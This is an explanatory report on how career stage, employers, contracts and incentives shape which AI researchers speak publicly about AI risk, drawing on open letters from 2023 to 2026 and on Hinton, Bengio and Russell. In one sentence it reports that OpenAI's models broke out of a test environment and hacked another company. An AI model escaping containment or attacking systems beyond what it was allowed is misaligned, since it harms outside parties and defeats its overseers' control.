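# Which AI Researchers Speak Publicly About Risk: Career Stage, Employers and Incentives

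## What decides whether an AI researcher speaks in public?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much harm the technology will do. Some think it could lead to human extinction, some worry more about jobs or faults in products already on sale, and others think most of the alarm is misplaced. The term "risk commentary" covers anything AI researchers say in public about harm from AI, including that the risk is small.

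Whether an AI researcher speaks publicly about risk depends partly on what they believe and partly on their job: who pays their salary, who can stop paying it, what their contract forbids, and whether a journalist would call them at all. If those conditions silence worried researchers more than unworried ones, or the reverse, the public gets a distorted picture of what the field thinks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how humanity might survive advanced AI, lists this kind of poor communication as a danger in itself. It calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and to the public, but leaves that work to social scientists.

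### The positions a researcher can hold

A doctoral student usually lives on a stipend for research or teaching, and the research money often comes from a grant that the student's adviser controls. A student can lose a place in the degree programme or in the lab separately. At Stanford University, a student is dismissed from the programme if a committee votes against admitting them to candidacy. Under the University of Utah's *Dismissal from Research Group*, an adviser who wants to remove a student from the lab should first provide a written improvement plan and allow at least two weeks for it to work. A student who leaves the lab mid-semester is likely to lose the tuition benefit too.

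About 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and about 32% went to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

Those who stay and become professors draw a university salary, while outside grants pay for much of their research. The usual American terms of employment go back to the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on. New professors serve a probation of at most seven years, during which they have, on paper, the same academic freedom as the rest of the faculty. But the university can let their appointments lapse if it gives a year's notice.

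A professor who passes probation gets tenure. AAUP's *Tenure* defines this as an indefinite post that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Dismissal for cause should, where possible, go before both a faculty committee and the governing board, and the professor should see the charges in writing and have a chance to answer them. The legal scholar William Van Alstyne points out, in a passage reproduced by the AAUP (2002), that tenure does not guarantee a job for life. The 1940 terms also leave professors free to speak as citizens, or "in a personal capacity", provided they try to make clear that they do not speak for the university.

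Most US academics lack the protection of tenure. In *Data Snapshot*, Colby used federal figures to estimate that about 23% of US faculty held full-time tenured posts in autumn 2023, down from 39% in 1987, and that 68% held posts with no route to tenure. Even at the leading research universities, about half of faculty held such posts. The teachers' union NEA (2026) gives a higher figure, with 61% of faculty at public research universities either tenured or on probation for tenure, but it appears to leave out part-time staff. Both sources cover all subjects, so the share among AI researchers may differ.

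Emeritus professors have retired but kept their title. They receive a pension instead of a salary and have no university job to lose by speaking publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and then spoke widely about the dangers of AI, is an emeritus professor.

University researchers may also receive company money. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that, in that neighbouring field, few researchers who regularly publish in top journals are fully independent. Direct industry funding looks rarer in AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimated that industry funded 9% of papers in 2022, while public and non-profit bodies were the main funders. But that figure covers only the funding of papers, and a professor may also consult for a company or work there part-time.

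Company scientists earn a salary and often receive shares. In the United States their jobs are normally "at will", which means the company can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason, except unlawful ones such as discrimination or retaliation, according to a Thomson Reuters guide for employers. A company can therefore dismiss a scientist over a newspaper interview unless a specific law protects the statement. The guide adds that employees on fixed-term contracts are likely to be exempt, because those contracts typically require good cause for dismissal.

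A company's executives also receive salary and shares, usually far more of both than its scientists. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, who can normally dismiss the other executives. Unlike the scientists, executives speak for the company as part of their job, and they approve the rules about who else may do so.

Independent researchers live on grants or work for a non-profit, rather than for an AI company or a university. They are only partly independent, because grant-makers have views about AI risk too. A grant-maker can rarely dismiss anyone in the middle of a grant, but it can decline to renew it.

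### What the contracts contain

Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) pay many researchers partly in shares or in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Holloway's *Vesting and Cliffs* defines vesting as the process of gaining full legal rights to them, which usually happens gradually and only while the person still works at the company. Carta's *What are stock options?* gives the example of a new employee with 100 options, of which 25 vest on the first anniversary and the rest vest monthly. An employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. Someone who leaves later keeps what has vested but usually has a limited time to buy the shares.

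Lawyers call that first wait the cliff. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) gives twelve months as the industry standard. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, it reports that OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it would abolish its cliff, which it had already cut to six months that April. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing the job before their first shares vested. Vesting does not forbid anyone to speak, but it raises the financial cost of losing the job on any particular day.

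Cal Poly Pomona's *Non-Disclosure / Confidential Disclosure Agreement* describes a non-disclosure agreement as obliging the parties to protect confidential information that either or both of them share. US Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines a non-disparagement clause as a contract term under which a party may not make a negative statement about another party in connection with the contract or dispute. Under that definition, a true statement can qualify if it is negative. A scientist who tells a reporter what an unreleased model can do has probably broken a non-disclosure agreement. One who says on a podcast that the company's managers are careless has revealed no secret, but could still be in breach of a non-disparagement clause.

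The law sets some limits on these clauses. The *Speak Out Act* makes them unenforceable only in certain disputes over sexual assault or harassment, so it does not protect a researcher who is worried about a model. The law firm Mintz (2025) says US employers also cannot stop staff from discussing wages and working conditions, taking part in government investigations, testifying in legal proceedings or making statements about workplace safety. Testimony under subpoena is also protected, according to National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*. None of these exceptions plainly covers an opinion article arguing that a company is building its next model too fast. Mintz adds that employers care most about non-disparagement after employees leave, when the duty of loyalty no longer restrains them.

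In publication review, a company checks its researchers' papers before they can be published. The review can protect trade secrets, catch errors, hold back dangerous detail or spare the company embarrassment, and outsiders who see only the published papers cannot tell which of these happened. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a count of the companies' published safety research, added an analysis of their incentives partly because some of their research is never published. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 59% supported prepublication review for work with some chance of doing harm. Because this result concerns harmful work, we can infer little from it about what researchers think of an employer softening a criticism.

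### From private belief to public opinion

To affect public opinion, a researcher must hold a view, be willing to state it, have permission to state it, and find an audience. Each step filters out some researchers.

Many researchers, such as a doctoral student who spends every working day on speech recognition, may not speak publicly about risk because they have never thought about whether AI endangers anyone. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests that researchers may form no opinion on the social significance of their work because the question lies outside their professional field. Career choice probably matters as well, since someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may decline to build it.

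Researchers' willingness to speak in public depends on what they expect to lose by it. An assistant professor a year from her tenure decision, for example, might give up on a newspaper article about AI risk because two senior colleagues joke about killer robots. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier catalogue of objections, lists several similar motives. Some people fear that talk of risk will endanger research funding, invite regulation or damage the field's reputation, and some are so tired of *Terminator* pictures in the press that they are put off the whole subject. Social scientists use the term preference falsification for cases where people under social pressure state a preference they do not privately hold. In a spiral of silence, people who believe they are in a minority stay quiet, which makes the minority look even smaller.

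The 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers gives a rough idea of how far willingness to speak out can lag behind opinion. In it, 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. When asked what they would do if their own organisation took up such work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and only 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. The two questions are not quite the same, and the second was hypothetical; it is easier to say one would resign or speak out than to do it.

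A researcher's contract and company rules determine whether she has permission to speak. In a common case, a scientist asks the press office whether she may talk to a journalist and hears back after the deadline. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a silent researcher lacks permission or is unwilling to speak. *Going public* (2023), a study of how commercial AI labs involve the public, offered interviewees anonymity, but the research team still suspected that many had held back, given that an interview could touch on trade secrets or misconduct.

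Whether a researcher is heard depends on other people. An editor with room for one quotation will choose a famous prizewinner over an unknown postdoctoral researcher, and may well choose the starkest sentence in the interview. If the quotation looks foolish to colleagues who read it, fewer of them will be willing to give interviews.

### Kinds of risk commentary

These filters may affect some messages more than others. The differences below are expectations based on the jobs and contracts, not measurements.

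Contracts may do less to stop scientists from speaking about extinction risk, because the subject is the technology as a whole and they can usually rely on published work without naming their employer or revealing secrets. Damage to their reputation is the more likely obstacle, because part of the field regards the subject as science fiction.

Contracts are more of an obstacle to speaking about the harms of a named product. The best evidence is often inside the company and covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and the criticism has an identifiable target, which non-disparagement clauses are designed to protect. An outside academic has no such contract but may lack the evidence.

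Several things may keep AI researchers from speaking publicly about economic harm, such as lost jobs or falling wages. Many feel that they have no expertise in labour markets and form no firm view, and journalists with questions about wages are more likely to call an economist. A company may also dislike its own staff predicting that its customers will lay people off.

Company employees seem to risk the least when they say that fears about AI are exaggerated, since such statements rarely hurt sales. But a sceptic may find it awkward to contradict company founders who often talk about catastrophe. Sceptics can also lack a motive to speak, since few people write articles about a danger they consider imaginary.

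The same person can be outspoken on one of these topics and silent on another. For example, a scientist who warns freely about extinction may have said nothing publicly about the chatbot her own team released last month.

### Why silence shows neither worry nor its absence

If a company scientist has no public statement on AI risk to his name, the public record doesn't show why. He may be frightened but bound by a contract, he may think the fears are silly and not worth his time, or he may have no opinion. He may even have given a careful interview that the newspaper cut.

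People interpret silence in whichever way suits them. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) offers a parallel from physics. It is a legal study of fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. It argues that physicists with private doubts would probably have feared for their careers. Doubters might also have stayed silent because they thought speaking would change nothing. If so, the lack of dissent among physicists was less reassuring than it seemed. But the argument is based only on incentives and does not show that any physicist had doubts and kept quiet.

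The opposite mistake is to assume that researchers who say nothing in public are unworried. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes Dubhashi and Lappin, who judged the probability of a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, to be exceedingly small and added that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed. They may have been right about their colleagues, but establishing what most researchers think requires a count of private views, which cannot be obtained from the public record.

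Interpreting researchers' silence requires knowing what share of worried researchers, and what share of unworried ones, state their views on AI risk in public. If those shares differ, the mix of views the public hears can differ from the mix among all researchers, even if everyone who speaks is sincere.

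## Who has issued public warnings about AI since 2023?

Open letters can help test the common view that public warnings about AI come mostly from people with little to lose, such as retired or tenured professors and researchers who live on grants, because signatories usually give their names and jobs. The heads of several AI companies signed one in May 2023, so senior signatories are not always independent. Signatures from ordinary researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies are a better test.

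### The pause letter, March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, asked all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) reported in *Why They're Worried* that the total passed 50,000 within two months.

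Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, wrote to 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people. Their course paper was not peer reviewed, and the sample probably over-represents academics, since they contacted people with public email addresses and added nearly every early signatory from MIT. The respondents ranged from retired academics to company chief executives, and most of those whose jobs the paper describes held university posts.

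The institute also influenced who appeared near the top of the list. In the weeks before publication, it had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry, so the early names partly reflect whom it chose to ask. Struckman and Kupiec point out that in the press coverage that followed, the public heard the opinions of Musk and of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, but almost nothing from the other signatories. News readers could easily have concluded that only famous people were worried.

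Many signatories disagreed with parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Almost none of those who replied to Struckman and Kupiec had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. But they shared a feeling that AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

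Very few people at the leading companies signed the letter. In its first weeks, the signatories included seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind, but none from Anthropic and probably none from OpenAI. The heads of those companies did not sign either. Employees may have thought a pause was a bad idea, worried about how their employer would react, or followed advice from company lawyers.

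### The extinction statement, May 2023

Two months later, many of the missing executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't say how to reduce it.

The first six people on the list are professors Geoffrey Hinton (emeritus), Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, and company heads Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hundreds of other scientists and experts signed, according to Time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the center verified signatures by email or personal contact.

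Some company scientists below the level of chief executive also signed, though they were hardly ordinary staff. They included David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the GPT models at OpenAI. The Decoder noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but that Meta had not, and neither had Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about extinction risk.

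By May 2023, some heads of AI companies had signed a public warning about human extinction, which their own companies might cause. Their signatures are weak evidence of whether a junior engineer could do the same, because executives decide what their company may say in public.

The difference between the two letters suggests that company heads object more to demands than to alarming language. Altman had criticised the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced but dropped the call for a pause.

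Critics were suspicious of the executives' motives. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, some people accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors. Others, including the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, pointed out that some of the main signatories had the power to enact a pause themselves.

Many AI ethics researchers objected that the 2023 letters neglected harm that AI was already doing. These researchers often warn about AI in public but would have had little reason to sign, so a count of signatories misses many warnings about present harms.

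### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made a much stronger demand in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

The short guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* says that leading researchers and other public figures signed this statement and the earlier ones, though the exact signatories varied with the ideas expressed. Without a breakdown of the signatories by job, it is unclear whether ordinary company staff had begun to speak up. The statement was probably difficult for them to sign because a ban would stop some of the work that frontier AI companies pay them to do, whereas the extinction statement required no change in anyone's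 job.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Before 2026, few people signed the letters that company staff wrote about AI risk. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote a letter asking for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. The letter had 13 signatories, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

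On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier".

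*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the letter does not call for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that so many people signed because the letter was carefully worded. It avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown", separates preparing to act from acting, and leaves out the full extent of the danger. A signatory can think a slowdown would be premature, or doubt that AI could cause extinction, and still agree that governments should have a plan.

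Most of the names were added by the end of launch day, after employees had already passed the letter around inside the companies. The list had 1,134 names by then. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, gave the figure as 1,324 shortly afterwards, and it later reached 1,386.

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list from that day. A classification of the first fifty signatories puts 18 at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Google, 3 at Meta and 2 elsewhere. Eighteen of the fifty have titles such as chief scientist, co-founder, vice-president, director or head.

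Because the site puts prominent people first, these fifty are more senior than the signatories as a whole. All of the first twelve hold one of those senior titles. Further down, most people either give no title or describe themselves as a "Member of Technical Staff", which can mean an engineer or researcher at almost any level. Recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer also signed. Of the four letters, this one has the clearest evidence of ordinary company staff taking a public position on AI risk.

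Some signatories changed category between letters. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta. The 2026 letter was meant for company employees to sign, so the lack of retired professors among its signatories does not show that they had stopped speaking publicly about AI risk.

Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories, 267 people, kept their names off the public list and gave only their employer. They made up about 35% of the signatories at Google, 24% at Anthropic and 18% at both OpenAI and Meta. By signing anonymously, they added to the total without identifying themselves to readers, colleagues or future employers. They agreed with the request but did not speak publicly in the way that named signatories did.

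### What share of staff signed?

The computer scientist Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn on 28 July. Mowshowitz reproduces the results.

| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | about 4% |

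These percentages are rough, mainly because the headcounts come from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves. The counts can include former employees who have not updated their profiles and miss current employees who have none. They also cover all staff, including sales, legal and recruitment, rather than only researchers. If half the people listed at OpenAI did no technical work and every signatory did, the share among technical staff would be 6.7% instead of 3.3%.

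The signatories and headcount used for the Google figure also cover different groups. The headcount of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google, so it must cover mainly the AI division, but the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Leaving them out would lower the share for DeepMind, and dividing by everyone at Google would lower it much further.

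The signature counts are less of a problem. Trask searched the letter's web page for company names, which could also have counted companies mentioned in comments. But akrolsmir gives similar figures for the same day, with 533 signatories at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. The total grew by about a fifth after that, so the final shares would be somewhat higher than those in the table.

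Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, guessed that the share who signed was 8 to 10%. With Trask's count of 1,095 signatures, that implies a pool of roughly 11,000 to 14,000 people, about half the number he found on LinkedIn. The smaller pool might be reasonable if the aim is to count only people whose work is close to AI research. Neither her guess nor Trask's figure gives a precise rate of speaking out.

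By either figure, at least nine out of ten people did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the letter, found it too weak or not heard about it in time, and others may have been afraid to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known employees, who signed at a much higher rate than 4%. If so, the difference between senior and junior staff is partly due to whom the organisers approached.

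Staff can sign a letter in much larger numbers when they care about the outcome and know that their colleagues are signing. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter over the board's dismissal of Altman. That letter concerned the immediate future of their own company, so the comparison with 2026 is loose.

Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, but its staff weren't necessarily three times as free to speak. People who worry about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic. Its chief executive and several co-founders also signed, while neither Altman nor Hassabis was on the launch-day list. Either difference could have raised Anthropic's rate.

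### When the employer approves

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter the day it appeared. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Employees had good reason to expect this support. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said on a podcast on the day of the letter that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI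 developers that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk starting it alone.

A signature is the strongest evidence of a person's willingness to speak when they may lose something by signing. An Anthropic engineer who signed on the first day was agreeing with her chief executive about a proposal that would also bind competitors. We can't tell from the list whether she would have signed even if her employer had been hostile, or whether she signed because her manager did.

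Google and Meta provide a slightly better test, since neither endorsed the letter. Google told Bloomberg that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment to CNN. By the end of launch day, 191 people at Google and 62 at Meta had signed, so at least some staff were willing to sign without their employer's explicit support. But a junior employee could reasonably have thought that signing was safe, because neither company publicly opposed the letter and senior people at both signed it, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

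The anonymous signatures are inconclusive. If staff hid their names mainly because their company had not endorsed the letter, anonymity should have been common at both Google and Meta. It was most common at Google, but no more common at Meta than at OpenAI. Meta's figure is based on only 11 anonymous people, and employees may have had other reasons for hiding their names, such as avoiding online abuse.

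One of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had signed the 2026 letter, but this alone does not show that the company punished anyone for signing. The letter is better evidence of how many employees will sign something their bosses also sign than of what happens to individual critics.

### What the signatories added

Seventy of the launch-day signatories, about 6%, left public comments, which reveal more about their individual opinions than their signatures do. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, wrote that trying to pace AI development would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research was the right thing to focus on and hoped that any new powers would not be excessive.

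Other commenters were far more alarmed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "insane and suicidal" when nobody knew how to keep them under control. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race". Edwards-Appell and Sawyer each count as one of the 1,386 signatures, so the total measures how many people wanted governments to prepare but indicates very little about how worried they were.

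The commenters spoke for themselves, not their companies. Some blamed competition across the industry, but hardly any criticized their own employer. One exception was Swante Scholz of Google, who feared that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited a specific failure, the hacking of Hugging Face, but OpenAI's models were responsible, not Meta's. This fits the expectation that employees find it easier to discuss the dangers of AI in general than the faults of their own company's products.

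Even a signature that carries little risk for the signer can make it easier for others to speak. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that people agree and know that others agree too. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had the same aim. An engineer who kept quiet because she thought few people on her team were worried may be more willing to speak after finding her colleagues on the list.

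### How far the original claim still holds

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so the claim that warnings come from independent people was already too simple then. The claim about seniority fits the 2023 letters better. Their organisers and the press both focused mostly on well-known people, and few ordinary employees of the leading companies signed the pause letter.

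By July 2026, the people signing public warnings were no longer all senior. Hundreds of company staff without senior titles had signed one under their own names. They were still a small minority of their companies' employees, and surveys would be needed to find out what the rest believed.

The claim may still be true in a narrower sense, because senior or independent researchers may be the most willing to criticise a particular company or to demand something the companies oppose. None of the four letters shows large numbers of current employees doing either.

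## Why do senior, tenured and independently funded researchers speak more easily?

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in April 2023, when he was 75, and became one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could wipe out humanity. His own explanations only partly support the apparent lesson of his case, that researchers must leave a company before they can speak.

### Why Hinton left Google

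Cade Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that Hinton quit to speak freely about the risks. Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or any other company in public while he worked there. He qualified this the same day in a tweet quoted by CNN, writing that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

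In later interviews he gave his age as the main reason. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn about AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he had wanted to retire and was making more programming mistakes. By his account, only the exact date was chosen so that he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference. The earlier and later accounts are compatible, but the later ones make it seem less likely that Google drove him out for being a critic.

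Hinton said Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and told him he could do whatever he liked on the subject. But "you kind of censor yourself," he told Bartlett. He felt it was wrong to say things that would damage the company, even if he could get away with it.

Hinton had behaved similarly in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work with the US military. He shared the objection but spoke privately to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin instead of signing, according to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*. His friend Yoshua Bengio says in the article that Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out, but was too loyal to do it.

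Hinton was still working at Google when the pause letter came out in March 2023, and he did not sign it. He also did not sign a letter a few days later in which 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, warned about the risks of AI. In May, after leaving Google, he signed the one-sentence extinction statement.

It is unclear whether Hinton's job kept him from signing. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the academic society's letter, so a senior company post did not make that impossible. Hinton might also have refused the pause letter even if he had already retired, since he doubted that anyone could limit AI development, as MIT Sloan reported from a conference that May.

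Hinton also spoke about AI's risks before he resigned from Google. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that in March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that people had to "think hard" about how to control computers that could improve themselves. He added that he did not want big for-profit companies to decide what is true. Two years earlier, in a speech to graduating students in Mumbai, he had said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". He gave no extinction warnings in 2021 because he did not yet believe in the danger, not because Google pressured him.

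TechPowerUp reports that he told the BBC he had good things to say about Google, and that they would be more credible if he did not work there.

### Bengio and Russell

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Unlike them, he spent most of his career at universities (University Affairs, *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, 2024). He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and kept his post at the Université de Montréal.

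But Bengio had been a professor for decades before he warned about catastrophe. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but still felt good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" from catastrophic outcomes. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off.

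ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2022–23. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable. His university post had always allowed him to say this, but he did not believe it until 2023.

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was worried earlier. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he publicly disputed colleagues' claims that superhuman AI was probably impossible. He also signed the pause letter. Sharma (2025) quotes him explaining that the letter did not ban AI research and was meant to give regulation time to catch up. Russell could say this without worrying about his employer's income, because Berkeley does not depend on selling chatbots.

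Hinton, Bengio and Russell all had secure incomes, control over their own time, famous names and long careers behind them. Any of these could explain why they found it easier to speak than a junior engineer would.

### What speaking could cost them

An emeritus professor who angers an AI company keeps his pension, while a 28-year-old engineer who does so may lose her job, her unvested shares and the references she will need for the rest of her career. If this difference explains why some researchers speak more easily, they should become more outspoken as their income becomes more secure.

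Hinton was financially secure by 2023, and part of his independence came from Google's money. He told Bartlett that he had joined Google at 65 because he wanted several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties, which he could not earn as an academic. Google paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students. He now says that being old and unemployed gives him an advantage over people still in the industry.

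If Google would have let Hinton speak, fear of punishment explains little of his earlier restraint. A law against retaliation can help an engineer who fears dismissal, but it would have made no difference to Hinton, who felt he owed the company loyalty.

The heads of AI companies are senior but not independent. In February 2026 Russell told an interviewer that each of them wanted to "disarm", but that investors would fire anyone who did so alone. According to Courthouse News, he said some had admitted this in public and others to him in private. He added that competitors would quickly replace a company that stopped (Fortune, 2026). He told NDTV that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only one who had said publicly that he wished he could stop.

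Outsiders cannot check what executives told Russell in private, and the account supports his case for regulation. If he is right, even people with more money than almost any professor feel unable to act on their worries. Yet three of these executives signed the extinction statement in 2023, so their investors may not mind public warnings as long as the company keeps building AI.

A good test would follow the same researchers through a change in job security, such as tenure, retirement or the vesting of their last shares. If they spoke up soon afterwards, and neither their fame nor their workload had changed, fear of loss would probably explain their earlier silence. Hinton is a poor test case because he became worried about AI only shortly before he resigned.

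Tenure ought to provide the clearest evidence, since universities grant it on a known date and it was originally meant to protect free speech and inquiry. For *Is tenure justified?*, Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2007) asked 1,004 randomly chosen faculty members at top-ranked American institutions how colleagues would typically respond to dilemmas in teaching and research. In their reply to critics, *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), they concluded that tenure has many important benefits but that fostering academic freedom is not one of them.

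This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the professors were predicting what their colleagues would do and may have been too cynical. The survey also could not show what the same professors would have dared to say without tenure. But the result is plausible, because tenure protects a professor's job but not her promotion, grants or popularity in the department. The US government pays people who report certain frauds against it, which suggests that safety from dismissal is not always enough to get people to come forward.

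Climate scientists seem to have held back for reasons unrelated to their jobs. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that these scientists, whom sceptics often accuse of alarmism, have tended instead to be too cautious in their predictions, which the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama". Some key measures of global warming turned out worse than scientists had projected, particularly in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research. Scientists also overstated some changes, but less often. The paper also discusses predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

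Brysse and her co-authors suggest that scientists' caution comes partly from scientific norms of being restrained, sceptical and unemotional. A scientist who has absorbed those norms may choose the milder of two defensible estimates without thinking about her employer. Senior professors have had the longest time to absorb these norms, so job security alone may not lead them to say everything they fear.

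The parallel with AI is limited. Climate scientists can check an old projection against a later temperature record or ice measurement, but nobody can yet check an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction. We therefore cannot tell whether cautious AI researchers are understating the danger or alarmed ones are overstating it.

### Free time

Interviews, articles and government hearings can take up whole days. A retired scientist can spare those days more easily than an assistant professor with two courses to teach and a tenure file to build. Hinton also had less research to give up, because he was finding it harder to program.

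Lack of time should keep researchers from speaking tours, which take weeks, more than from signing letters, which takes minutes. If junior researchers were quiet only because they were busy, they would sign letters about as often as senior ones and be absent mainly from conferences and television. Few ordinary staff at the leading companies signed the pause letter in 2023, and lack of time cannot have been the reason.

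Bengio has had little free time. When he began to warn about AI, he was a professor and the scientific director of two research institutes. He has since joined a United Nations advisory board and taken charge of an international report on AI's capabilities and risks.

Bentley and Kyvik (2011), in *Academic Staff and Public Communication*, surveyed academics in 13 countries and found that those who wrote popular articles held higher ranks and published more research than those who did not. But most popular science writing explains a discovery without upsetting anyone. Academics who happily write about black holes for a magazine may be much less willing to criticise a company that funds their department.

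Sabbaticals could show how much free time affects whether researchers speak publicly. A professor on sabbatical has the same tenure and reputation as the year before, but no classes. If professors made many more public statements about risk on sabbatical, the extra time would be a good explanation.

### Fame

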